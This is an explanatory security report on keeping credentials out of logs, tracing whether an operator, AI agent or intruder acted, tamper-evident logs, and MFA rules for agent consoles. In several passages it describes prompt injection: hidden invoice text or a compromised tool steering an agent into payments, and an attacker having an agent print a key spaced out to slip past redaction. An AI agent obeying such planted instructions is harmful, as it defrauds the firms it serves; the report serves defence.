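Secrets can end up in logs by accident. Programs send keys in request headers, and developers often log all the headers while looking for a fault. *Secrets in Logs*, a developer's note from 2020, points out that web servers normally log web addresses in full, including any tokens they contain, and that error handling may save whatever the program was working on when it failed. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns against logging whole objects, because a customer record or a connection setting may include a secret that the developer has forgotten about. If a user types their password into the username box, the log of failed logins may also record it as a username.

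Agents add more ways for credentials to end up in logs. A console often records an agent's prompts and the output of its tools so that operators can see why the agent acted as it did. If Luis pastes a key into a chat with billing-07, the key becomes part of that record. The same happens if a tool prints settings that include the key, or if the bank returns an error message that quotes a request containing it.

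One mistake can also put many copies of a credential in the log, because the model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If a tool prints a key at step 3 of a 20-step job, a log of full prompts will contain it in the output of step 3 and again in each of the next 17 prompts. If an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the key.

### Okta's support files in 2023

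The best-known theft of credentials from diagnostic records took place at Okta. Its support staff often asked customers for HAR files, which record a browser's traffic with a website and help reproduce a fault. These files can contain working session tokens. According to Okta's November 2023 account, an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October, and used tokens from the files to take over the sessions of five of those customers.

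One of them, the security company BeyondTrust, reported that someone used a session cookie from an administrator's HAR file within 30 minutes of the upload. BeyondTrust's settings blocked the intruder from the main administration page, but the intruder could still use the cookie on the interface behind that page and created a new account there. As with other stolen session tokens, a strong login could not have prevented this.

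Okta's investigators also missed the intruder's downloads for two weeks because its logs recorded access to the same file in different ways. Opening a file from a support case produced one type of event with one identifier, while opening it from a general list, as the intruder did, produced a different type with a different identifier. The investigators searched for the first type and found the downloads only after BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious network address to look for. A log therefore needs to refer to the same file or credential in the same way wherever it appears.

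Okta afterwards advised removing tokens and cookies from HAR files before sharing them. The wholesaler should also end the recorded session as soon as recording finishes, in case any tokens or cookies were missed.

### How often do agent tools print secrets?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often add-on skills print credentials in their output. Agent software feeds that output back to the model, and an attacker can later use prompt injection to try to extract the credentials. Neither study covered companies' own logs, but a log that records tool output would capture the same credentials.

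*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. The researchers searched the files for signs of credentials and ran the 3,156 suspicious skills in isolated containers. Each container held fake credentials with a unique marker, so the researchers could recognise them wherever they appeared. They ran each skill three times normally and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read, then reviewed the results by hand.

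The study found 1,371 leaks that came from carelessness rather than malice. Of these, 1,007 were secrets exposed through debug messages and similar output, in 352 skills (about 2% of the sample). One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token, probably because its developer had found that useful while testing.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found far fewer leaks. They scanned the code of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the sharing site for OpenClaw skills, and traced credentials from where a program reads them to where it prints something. The scan flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of these, the code near the print command also mentioned a credential. The researchers checked all 433 by hand and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed something harmless,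 such as a server's address or the name of a key. From a sample of the other flagged skills, Li and colleagues estimated about 125 more leaks, for a total of roughly 0.3% of the skills on the site.

The rates differ by a factor of about seven. Running a skill reveals secrets that appear only at run time, which a code scan can miss, so the ClawHub figure is probably too low. The two marketplaces may also differ in quality, and the studies did not define a leak in quite the same way. If an operator installs 20 skills at random, the chance that at least one prints a secret is:

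at 0.3%: 1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 6%

at 2%: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Even the lower figure is high enough for the wholesaler to test each skill before its agents use it.

Programs that connect agents to tools can have the same fault. In March 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed one such program, jimeng-web-mcp, because an attacker could obtain sensitive information from its log. The entry gives few other details. *Logging hygiene*, published by the software company Progress in February 2026, tells administrators to always mask service-account tokens and to record full requests only during short, controlled debugging sessions. It makes masking users' tokens optional, which is weaker than OWASP's rule and hard to justify, since a user's token may give as much access as a service account's.

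### What automatic redaction misses

Redaction software searches log entries for secrets and removes them. It is a useful second safeguard, but it can remove only the secrets it detects.

Many tools look for known patterns. *I don't think you should be logging that?* (2022), a developer's blog post, suggests searching for "client_secret=" and for "eyJ", which begins most JSON Web Tokens because it is how base64 encodes their opening characters. If a program encodes the token in base64 again, the result starts with "ZXlK" and the search misses it. Patterns also miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, or a key that the program splits across two log entries. An attacker who can influence an agent's output can evade the patterns by having the agent print the key with a space after every character.

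Broader patterns catch more secrets but also remove information investigators need. If the wholesaler deleted every long string of letters and digits, it would lose the certificate thumbprints along with the keys.

Other tools choose what to hide by field rather than by pattern, and they depend on how a program labels its data. Vault hashes text values but not numbers, so a PIN sent as a number appears in the log unchanged. By default, it also doesn't hash the request headers it records. Administrators can turn on hashing for headers, and HashiCorp recommends sending sensitive numbers as text.

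Redaction software can also have faults. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2024-01* (2024) describes a flaw that affected Vault from version 1.15.0 until it was fixed in 1.15.5. If an administrator turned off hashing for one log, Vault might write unhashed secrets to other logs where hashing was still on, so checking those logs' settings would not have revealed the problem.

The timing of redaction also matters. OWASP notes that some systems redact log entries after collecting them but before displaying them. This hides the secret from someone reading the screen, but not from someone who copies the stored files or a backup.

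Building each entry from a short list of permitted fields, as in the good entry for billing-07, is safer. A new request header then stays out of the log unless someone adds it to the list. The list works less well for prompts and tool output, which are free text. The wholesaler could keep full transcripts separately, give fewer people access and delete them sooner. Keeping the bank key in the intermediary, out of billing-07's reach, helps more than any filter.

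MITRE rates automated code scanning as highly effective at finding this weakness, but Li and colleagues found about 20 alerts for every real leak among the cases they checked. That ratio is tolerable for one company's own code, where a developer might have 20 alerts to read, but not for a marketplace with thousands.

If a real key does reach a log, the wholesaler should replace the key before cleaning the log, because copies may already be in backups, in a support ticket or with the company that stores the logs. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem with skills. Developers removed credentials from 107 public code repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

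The wholesaler can also use the researchers' test. Luis gives a test copy of billing-07 a fake bank key with a unique marker, has it process some invoices, and makes a few payments fail so that the system writes error messages. Then he searches every log, transcript and support file for the marker, including its base64 form. He should repeat the test after each software update, because one introduced the Vault flaw.

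## Can the logs show whether an operator, an agent or an intruder acted?

A log can show which credential was used, but not directly who controlled it at the time or whether anyone with the right to authorise the action had done so. An investigator has to infer both from other evidence, and how well they can do this depends mostly on what the company chose to record beforehand.

### Use, control and authority

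In the earlier break-in, an intruder got hold of Dana's session at six in the evening and changed the agents' instructions. The console logged the change under Dana's name because it received her token. The entry could look the same if Dana had made the change herself.

| What happened | Credential in the log | Who controlled it | Who authorised the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana edits the instructions | Dana's session | Dana | Dana, within her role |
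| An intruder copies her token and makes the edit | Dana's session | The intruder | Nobody |
| A caller tricks Dana into making the edit | Dana's session | Dana | Dana, on false information |
| Hidden text in an invoice steers billing-07 | billing-07's certificate | billing-07 | Nobody, for that payment |

The last row is specific to agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent still passes every cryptographic check, because its credentials remain valid while it follows an attacker's instructions. Authority can also lapse without an attack. Blackburn and colleagues describe an agent that produces a valid signature after the person who delegated authority to it has lost that authority.

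### Naming both the person and the agent

A delegation record shows on whose behalf an agent acts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, describes the usual way to create one. If Dana asks the agent billing-07 to enter an urgent invoice in the ledger, the record shows that billing-07 is acting for Dana.

1. billing-07 sends two tokens to the authorisation server. One represents Dana and the other represents billing-07.
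2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether billing-07 may act for Dana. Her token can name billing-07 as a permitted representative, in a field called may_act.
3. The server issues a new token for use at the ledger. Its "sub" field (for subject) names Dana, and its "act" field (for actor) names billing-07.
4. The ledger checks the token and writes both names in its log.

If billing-07 sends only Dana's token, the new token names only Dana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because no one can tell the agent from the person in the ledger. The same happens if Dana gives billing-07 her password or session token. South reports that services often log an agent's requests this way today. If money then goes missing, neither Dana nor Luis can show whether the request came from her or the agent.

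Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee a delegation record, because the server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. The wholesaler should inspect a few real tokens before relying on them.

A delegation record shows that Dana gave billing-07 certain rights, perhaps months ago, but not that she asked for this ledger entry. Cancelling her original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, so the log could show billing-07 acting for Dana after Luis has suspended her account. The log should therefore also record when she gave the permission, what it covered and when it expires.

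When billing-07 processes invoices overnight without anyone requesting each one, the log entries should name only billing-07 and refer to the approved instructions it was following. Adding Dana's name would make her responsible for 480 invoices a day that she never saw.

### What is lost when agents hand work on

Suppose billing-07 calls a second agent to match the invoice to an order, and the second agent calls a third to update the ledger. Under RFC 8693, each new token can list the earlier agents inside the "act" field, with the most recent outermost. The earlier names are only a history, and services must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access.

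*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says the standard doesn't specify how to build or check this list over several exchanges. Companies have to invent their own conventions, and a server could leave billing-07 off the list and still issue a valid token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

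If the list is missing, only the third agent appears in the ledger's log, and Luis has to work backwards through the logs of the other two agents. He may be unable to do this if one of those agents belongs to another company. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that, by the third or fourth handover, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what.

Prasad and colleagues propose giving each task an identifier that stays the same throughout. In the simpler version, the authorisation server attests to the list of agents. In the stronger version, each agent also signs its own step, and each step is linked to the ones before it, so an auditor can check that a particular agent took part. The proposal is still a working draft.

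Signatures would not show whether the request changed on the way. If the second agent turned "check this invoice" into "pay this invoice", the list of names would still be correct.

For now, the wholesaler can pass the request number from its log entries through all its agents. This links the entries but proves nothing by itself, because a compromised agent could attach any number.

### What to record about the operator's login

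The log entry for a change to the console should let Luis reconstruct the login behind it.

| What to record | Example | What it helps Luis work out |
|---|---|---|
| Login method | Security key with PIN, and which of Dana's two keys | Whether a fake page could have relayed the login |
| Times | Login at 08:55, change at 18:04 | How long a thief had to copy the token |
| Device | Dana's laptop, confirmed by its security chip | Whether the session moved to another computer |
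| Session | A reference to the session, and the network address of each request | Which actions belong together |
| Fresh login | Security key at 18:03, or none | Whether anyone had to touch the key before the change |
| Exact change | The old and new text, with version numbers | What the agents were told to do |
| Approver | Luis, his own session and the version he approved | Whether he agreed to this text or a different one |

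"MFA: yes" is not enough for the first row, because it could describe either a security key or an app code that a phisher relayed. A device name supplied by the browser is weak evidence, since an attacker's browser can supply the same name. An entry that reads "instructions updated" would not show Luis what had changed.

### What AWS and Microsoft log

CloudTrail records activity in Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the fields that identify who made a request. Microsoft's equivalent for logins is Entra, which many companies use for both staff and agents.

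| | AWS CloudTrail | Microsoft Entra |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | An access key identifier, which may be blank, or an identifier for some tokens | A token identifier |
| MFA | True or false | Whether the login needed MFA and how it met the requirement |
| Session | When AWS issued the temporary credentials, and sometimes a sign-in session identifier | A session identifier |
| Person behind the request | A "source identity", if an administrator has set it up, or the user an Identity Center request was for | The user, alongside the agent |
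| Agent | No identity type specifically for AI agents | The kind of agent identity and the template it came from |

If someone signs in to AWS with MFA and then takes on a role (a temporary set of permissions), CloudTrail also records their actions under that role as authenticated with MFA. The MFA field describes the earlier login, so it doesn't show that the same person was still in control when an action took place.

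CloudTrail's source identity is more useful for tracing a person. Red Canary, a security company, shows that it stays attached as a user switches between roles, so an investigator can trace the final action back to that user. However, the company using CloudTrail has to configure source identity before the incident. When an outside supplier uses delegated access, CloudTrail records the supplier's account number, which doesn't identify the employee or agent responsible.

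In May 2026, Microsoft told customers that its audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities by default. By September, it was documenting a field called agentType to make that distinction. The May guidance also warned that logs of requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for its services, did not separate agents from other users and applications.

Good labels help only if somebody looks for them, and Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts do not recognise the new values.

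### Tracing one email through three logs

For *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Matt Graeber staged an incident to show what an investigator can learn from these logs. An agent used his account to email another company's finance chief with the subject "Here is your invoice".

1. The mail log named both the agent and Graeber's account, but the network address it gave belonged to Microsoft.
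2. Graeber used the token's identifier and the request's identifier to find the matching entry in the Graph log, which contained the real network address.
3. He used the token's identifier again to find the sign-in entry, which gave the agent's name, Agent001, and its permissions.

An investigator who checked only the mail log would have traced the email to Microsoft's own network. A separate audit entry showed that, about 20 minutes before the email, Graeber had consented to the agent acting for him. The entry also included the old and new values of the permission.

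No field stated that the agent was acting on a user's behalf, so Graeber had to infer it from two other fields. The device identifier was blank. The log recorded MFA as "satisfied by claim in the token", which means that the token carried evidence of an earlier MFA check, so nobody had to pass a new one. Together the logs show that Agent001 sent the email with Graeber's rights, but not whether he asked it to, because none of these entries contains his instructions to the agent.

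### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder who can edit the log can remove this kind of evidence. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a value calculated from its own contents and the value before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a toy version, three entries record payments of $1,240, $4,800 and $310. Each value comes from multiplying the previous value by three, adding the payment and keeping the last three digits.

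value 1: 1,240 → 240

value 2: 3 × 240 + 4,800 = 5,520 → 520

value 3: 3 × 520 + 310 = 1,870 → 870

If an intruder changes $4,800 to $480, recalculating the second and third values gives 200 and 910. The log still contains 520 and 870, so the check fails. It is easy to find another payment that gives 520 in this toy version, but finding a different entry with the same hash is not feasible with SHA-256.

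But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every value after the change. The log then ends in 910 and passes the check. Luis can catch this only if he has a copy of 870 somewhere the intruder can't reach. Otsuka and colleagues describe AuditableLLM, a hash-chained log of changes to AI models, and consider undetected edits computationally infeasible. That is true only if the person checking has a trustworthy copy of a later hash.

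The wholesaler should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside service that neither operator can edit. The count helps reveal deletions from the end of the log. At one log entry per invoice, sending a hash every hour would leave up to 800 recent entries open to rewriting, while sending one every minute would leave about 13. The outside service should also keep a copy of the entries, because a hash can reveal a change but can't restore the original text.

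The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. At the wholesaler, the intermediary that makes the payments can write the entries. If billing-07 also records its own actions, the company should store that record separately and compare it with the intermediary's.

### Accurate records of a misused agent

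A sealed log can still name the wrong person, because the seal shows only that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it. If an intruder uses Dana's session to edit the instructions, the entry will name Dana and the seal will remain intact.

The same problem arises in the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical example of a procurement agent. An attacker misuses the agent through a minor tool to change contracts and approve payments, but the logs look legitimate and no alert goes off. The organisation had given the agent broad access to avoid delays and had reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents had come to trust the agent's output.

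Every entry in that log could be true, since the procurement agent did approve the payments, using its own credential and within its permissions. A stronger credential or a better hash chain would not expose the fraud, because the entries don't record what led the agent to approve the payments.

The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. In this scenario, those records could show that the compromised tool supplied new instructions just before each approval. Evidence from outside the system would also help, such as a supplier's copy of its contract, which would show the change and which the attacker could not reach through the agent.

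### One theft, two sets of records

Suppose a supplier tells the wholesaler that a $4,800 payment never arrived. Luis finds six relevant entries. The company has not yet introduced two-person approval, so one session could change the instructions.

In one version of the story, Dana, Luis and a backup script share one administrator key, and the 40 agents share one bank key. In the other, every operator and agent has a separate identity.

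| Time | With shared keys | With separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | "admin" connected | Dana logged in with her security key on her laptop and began session 410 |
| 18:02 | "admin" opened the settings | Session 410 opened the settings from a new network address, with no device check |
| 18:04 | "admin" changed the instructions | Session 410 replaced version 48 with version 49, adding a sentence about new bank details, with no fresh login |
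| 19:00 | Agents started a batch | billing-07 started on server-2 with its own certificate and version 49 |
| 19:12 | The bank accepted $4,800 | billing-07 paid supplier 118 $4,800, to an account the supplier had not used before |
| 08:05 next day | "admin" changed the instructions | Luis restored version 48 after a fresh login with his security key |

The shared-key records show only that someone with the administrator key changed the instructions and someone with the bank key later made a payment. Luis can't tell from the log whether "admin" was Dana, himself, the script or a thief, or which of the two "admin" edits was his repair.

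The records with separate identities support much more, though still not everything.

| Question | Shared keys | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Whose login led to the edit? | Unknown | Dana's |
| Did Dana make the edit? | Unknown | Probably not, but the log doesn't prove it |
| What changed? | Unknown | One sentence about bank details |
| Which agent paid? | Any of 40, or a thief with the bank key | billing-07, unless someone stole its certificate and private key |
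| Why did it pay the new account? | Unknown | Probably because of the new sentence |
| Which other payments need checking? | All of them since 18:04, and perhaps earlier | First, those made under version 49 to new accounts |

The new network address suggests a thief, but Dana might have gone home and reconnected. Suppose she changes networks during 5% of her evening sessions, while 90% of thieves would appear at a new address. The new address is then 18 times as likely if someone stole her session:

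0.90 / 0.05 = 18

If Luis thought theft and an edit by Dana were equally likely before he saw the address, he should now put the chance of theft at about 95%. If he had started at 10%, he should now put it at about 67%. Neither figure is high enough to treat the matter as settled, so he could also ask Dana and check whether her laptop was switched on at 18:04.

Luis also needs to check why billing-07 made the payment, because a poisoned invoice could have had the same effect as the new sentence. If other agents also started paying new accounts after they loaded version 49, the sentence is the likely cause. If only billing-07 did, Luis should examine the invoice it read.

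Separate identities would help less if the intruder had put malware on Dana's laptop. The 18:02 entry would then show her usual address and device, as if she had made the edit.

### Can an operator still deny an action?

Security specialists disagree about whether logs can provide non-repudiation for agents, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS, in which two programs prove their identities to each other with certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". Lin and colleagues go further and want an agent's actions to be "irrefutably traceable" to its owner. Their system links each agent to its owner's biometric data, checks that data before the owner can use the agent, and records the link on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist alteration.

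The claim for mutual TLS is too strong. The certificates prove that each program held its private key when the connection began. After that, both sides protect their messages with shared keys, so the ledger doesn't get a signed payment request that an auditor could inspect. Otsuka and colleagues add that if a request passes through several services, the later ones can't see the original caller's certificate.

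Biometrics are stronger evidence that Dana was present, but they don't show what she believed she was approving. The signers at Bybit used their own devices and still approved a transfer that none of them intended, because their screens showed false information. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that the person can't credibly deny it.

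Logs can still rule out some denials. If Dana's security key signed the exact text of version 49, she can't plausibly blame a stolen password or a copied session token. She could say the console showed her different text or a caller deceived her. If the signature came from a shared administrator key instead, she could also blame anyone else who had the key.

Separate identities and an outside copy of the log also protect Dana from a false accusation. Luis is an administrator too, and if he could rewrite the log, he could make his own edit look like hers.

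### The cost in privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to clear Dana also reveals a lot about her. The sign-in entry in Graeber's example included a city and map coordinates. A year of such entries could show when Dana starts work, how often she travels and when she logs in from home. Otsuka and colleagues see a basic conflict between investigation, which requires linking events over time, and privacy, which requires keeping them unlinked. They know of no framework that achieves both.

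Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the necessary data in tokens, and sometimes using a pseudonym in place of a person's name. The wholesaler could similarly log Dana as a number and store the list linking numbers to names separately. This would discourage casual browsing, but it would not protect her from someone with access to both the log and the list.

Storage is a smaller problem unless the company also keeps everything its agents read and write. The agents handle 19,200 invoices a day. At an assumed 2 kilobytes per entry, structured logs would take up about 14 gigabytes a year. If each invoice takes 20 steps and the log saves the whole conversation at every step, at an average of 50 kilobytes, the total is about 500 times as large:

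19,200 × 20 × 50 kilobytes × 365 ≈ 7 terabytes a year

Much of this is repeated text. If each step adds the same amount of text, saving only the new text would reduce the total to about 0.7 terabytes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storage-efficient logging for this reason, and warn that repetitive records make it harder to find the important ones.

The wholesaler could keep the structured entries for as long as it might need to investigate, subject to any legal limits. If it suspects a break-in, it should stop deleting full conversations, because one may be the only record of the text that misled an agent. It should also log every search of the operators' login records and let Dana see who has looked at hers.

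## What do laws, standards and products require?

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duties to use MFA on an agent console come from general cybersecurity and financial rules. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI do not mention MFA. Official advice on agents covers the agents' credentials in detail but their operators' logins only briefly. Much of the work on agent identity standards is unfinished. Some vendors have gone further than the law and no longer let administrators log in with only one factor.

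### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. The duties would cover an agent that screened the wholesaler's job applicants, but not the 40 agents that pay its suppliers' invoices, because that use is not on the list.

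These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

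Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text. Three of its articles matter most for a console.

| Article | What a high-risk system must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | Whether most logs must identify the operator or the credential |
| 14, human oversight | Let people monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state | How those people log in |
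| 15, cybersecurity | Resist outsiders who try to alter it by exploiting vulnerabilities | Which protections are enough, beyond being appropriate to the risk |

Article 15 comes closest to a rule on logins. A console that accepts an authenticator app code relayed from a fake login page arguably has a vulnerability that outsiders can exploit. But a provider could reply that the article covers flaws in the software, not an operator who gives away a code. Whether the Act requires MFA is therefore a matter of interpretation. The three articles also govern how a system is designed, while the company that uses it often decides how its staff log in.

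The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must identify the people who verified each result, and two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement for police and border authorities. The requirement resembles two-person approval for changes to a system's settings, but it applies to decisions about a person.

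Technical standards could settle some of these questions, because the Act presumes that a system built to the official European standards complies. The European Parliament's timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. Companies therefore have no official standard to consult on which login would satisfy Article 15.

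One duty in the Act does apply to an EU company like the wholesaler, because it covers all AI systems. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. The wholesaler would have to help Dana and Luis understand their agents, but this duty would not stop it from letting them log in with only a password.

### Cybersecurity and financial rules

Several general laws cover logins. None was written for AI agents, but an agent console is part of a company's computer systems.

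| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires for logins | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | MFA or continuous authentication "where appropriate" | Yes, through national laws |
| DORA, an EU regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Strong authentication, including for privileged access | Since January 2025 |
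| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | MFA for anyone using the firm's information systems, with limited exceptions | In full since November 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation | Makers of software and connected devices | Protection against unauthorised access, and secure default settings | Main duties due from December 2027 |

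NIS2 covers food distribution, so it would apply to the wholesaler if it sells food in the EU and has at least 50 employees. A furniture wholesaler of the same size would probably fall outside the directive. NIS2 requires MFA "where appropriate", which leaves some room for argument, but MFA seems clearly appropriate for a console that pays suppliers.

The EU's more detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers and some other digital businesses require strong authentication, such as MFA, for privileged and administrative accounts. This protects a company that hosts an agent platform if someone steals its administrators' passwords. The rules do not clearly oblige the company to require MFA from a customer such as Dana.

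A bank's agent console falls most clearly within DORA because an operator who can change agents' permissions has privileged access. New York's regulation needs less interpretation because it names MFA and covers everyone who uses the systems. The regulation lets a firm's security chief approve an equally secure alternative in writing.

The Cyber Resilience Act could eventually matter most to companies that sell console software, because it makes manufacturers responsible for secure defaults. It largely exempts free, open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

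None of these rules specifically demands phishing-resistant authentication, so a company could satisfy the MFA requirements with app codes.

### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate published the non-binding guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with two US agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Letting an agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 without anyone's approval probably goes against this recommendation, although the agencies do not define "low-risk".

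Besides the attestation and separate certificates described earlier, they advise that the agent present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged request and that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature.

The agencies want a central service to check privileges for each request as it happens. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at startup. An attacker who has compromised the agent's scheduling tool can then use the agent to manage customers' accounts.

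The agencies recommend logging every change to an identity or its privileges, along with the agents' internal steps. They also want several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the logs. At the wholesaler, Luis could check the payments that billing-07 reports against the bank's records.

There is much less advice on operators' own logins. The guidance on running agents has ten recommendations under "Privileges and authentication". Nearly all concern agents, though the one about checking who is calling an interface also covers users. Appendix A, which lists security measures to take before adopting agents, includes "implement strong authentication" but does not define it. The guidance never mentions MFA, so a company could follow almost all of it and still let operators log in with only a password.

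This is partly due to how governments divide up their advice. CISA's advice after the Stryker attack covers administrators' logins, but a team that starts with the guidance on agents could easily miss it.

### NIST's agent identity project

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues were still asking basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They proposed to focus on agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The planned result is a practice guide based on a working example that NIST would build with commercial products.

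The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. As of mid-November, NCCoE's official project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the draft project description as a future step, and the practice guide is further off.

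The "SI" in the project's name stands for "super intelligence". A presidential order in September told departments to use that term instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The project's subject has not changed.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on the comments and on discussions with companies. It warns against agents that share people's logins, carry permanent keys or ask for approval too often. It also describes a risk in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. One MCP feature lets an agent pause its task to ask the user for more information, and someone could use it to ask for a password. The protocol's designers warn against using it that way. Dana should never type a credential into a conversation with an agent, even if the request appears inside the genuine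 console.

NIST is also working on control overlays, which are selections from its catalogue of security measures, adapted to a particular use. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue, which US federal agencies must use, already includes MFA for privileged accounts at every security level. It also contains a measure for two-person approval, which is not in any of the standard sets but could be added in an overlay for agents.

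### Which standards are finished?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the standards that these plans rely on. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so a document on the IETF's website may have no official backing.

| Standard or proposal | What it would do for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and DPoP | Give an agent limited access and tie its token to a key | Published |
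| SPIFFE | Identify the running process | In use |
| WIMSE | Carry a program's identity between different systems | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass a task's limits along a chain of agents | In development |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let a company's login provider vouch for access to another application | In development |
| AIMS | Combine existing standards into one design for agents | Individual draft |

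Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the AIMS draft in April 2026 and found that its security sections were still unwritten. Authentication was the most mature area across the standards they examined. The hardest remaining problem was permission that passes through several agents, and the proposals described earlier for recording such chains are also still drafts.

The unfinished standards mostly concern agents rather than operators. Passkey technology and the OAuth rules for requiring a fresh login are well established, so the wholesaler can protect Dana's account now and adopt the newer standards for billing-07 when they are ready.

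### What vendors enforce

A vendor can move its customers to MFA without waiting for a law, as Okta did with its administrator console. The console had always required MFA by default, but customers could weaken the setting, and many did. Some administrators did not know their rules allowed a login with one factor. Okta began removing that option in 2024. It had enforced MFA for 99% of the affected customers within four months and for all of them within a year. New customers cannot turn it off.

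Customers' objections were mostly practical. Some already completed MFA with another login provider, so Okta began accepting that provider's confirmation. Others relied on a password that was stored in a vault and changed regularly, and Okta persuaded them to add a second factor.

Okta's solution for automated test accounts is less convincing. Okta advises customers to store the secret for generating app codes in the same vault as the password, so that a program can supply both the code and the password. This satisfies the MFA rule but keeps both secrets in one place, the same weakness that makes MFA a poor fit for agents.

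The other large vendors have set different requirements. The table covers the requirements for administering each service, which is not always a dedicated agent console.

| Vendor | What it enforces | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Two different kinds of factor for every console administrator | Phishing-resistant methods |
| Microsoft | MFA for its main administration sites, phased in from October 2024; these include the Microsoft 365 admin center, which holds the controls for agents | Phishing-resistant methods |
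| Amazon Web Services | MFA for root users, who have full control of an account, extended to all account types in 2025 | MFA for other users, even those with wide permissions |
| Google Cloud | A phased move to mandatory MFA, announced in November 2024 | The choice of second factor |
| OpenClaw | A token or password, and approval of new browsers, in a normal setup | Any conventional second factor |

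Amazon's root-user rule protects the most powerful account, which companies are supposed to use rarely. An operator with an ordinary account could still have permission to change every agent. OpenClaw's approval step for new browsers helps against a stolen token but does not verify the person using an approved browser.

MFA does not make up for weak approval defaults, such as Anthropic's, described earlier.

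### Where the rules leave gaps

The MFA rules mostly concern people who log in, so they fit the administrator API keys described earlier poorly. A company could give Dana a security key, pass an inspection, and still leave a permanent API key with the same powers in a script. Broader rules on access control might cover that API key, but they leave much more to the company's judgement.

None of the laws discussed here requires a second person to approve changes to agents' instructions. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions by agents. That recommendation would cover a large payment more clearly than an operator's edit to the instructions that govern all payments.

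It is also unclear who pays when these controls fail. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore, and report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. If an intruder changes one sentence and billing-07 pays the wrong account, the supplier, the wholesaler and the bank would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary law.

### Should the law require specific logins?

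Okta's experience is good evidence for a mandate. Its secure default did not protect customers who turned it off, sometimes unknowingly, and nearly all of them adopted MFA once they had to. A weak login can also harm other people, such as an unpaid supplier who had no say in how Dana logs in and no way to check.

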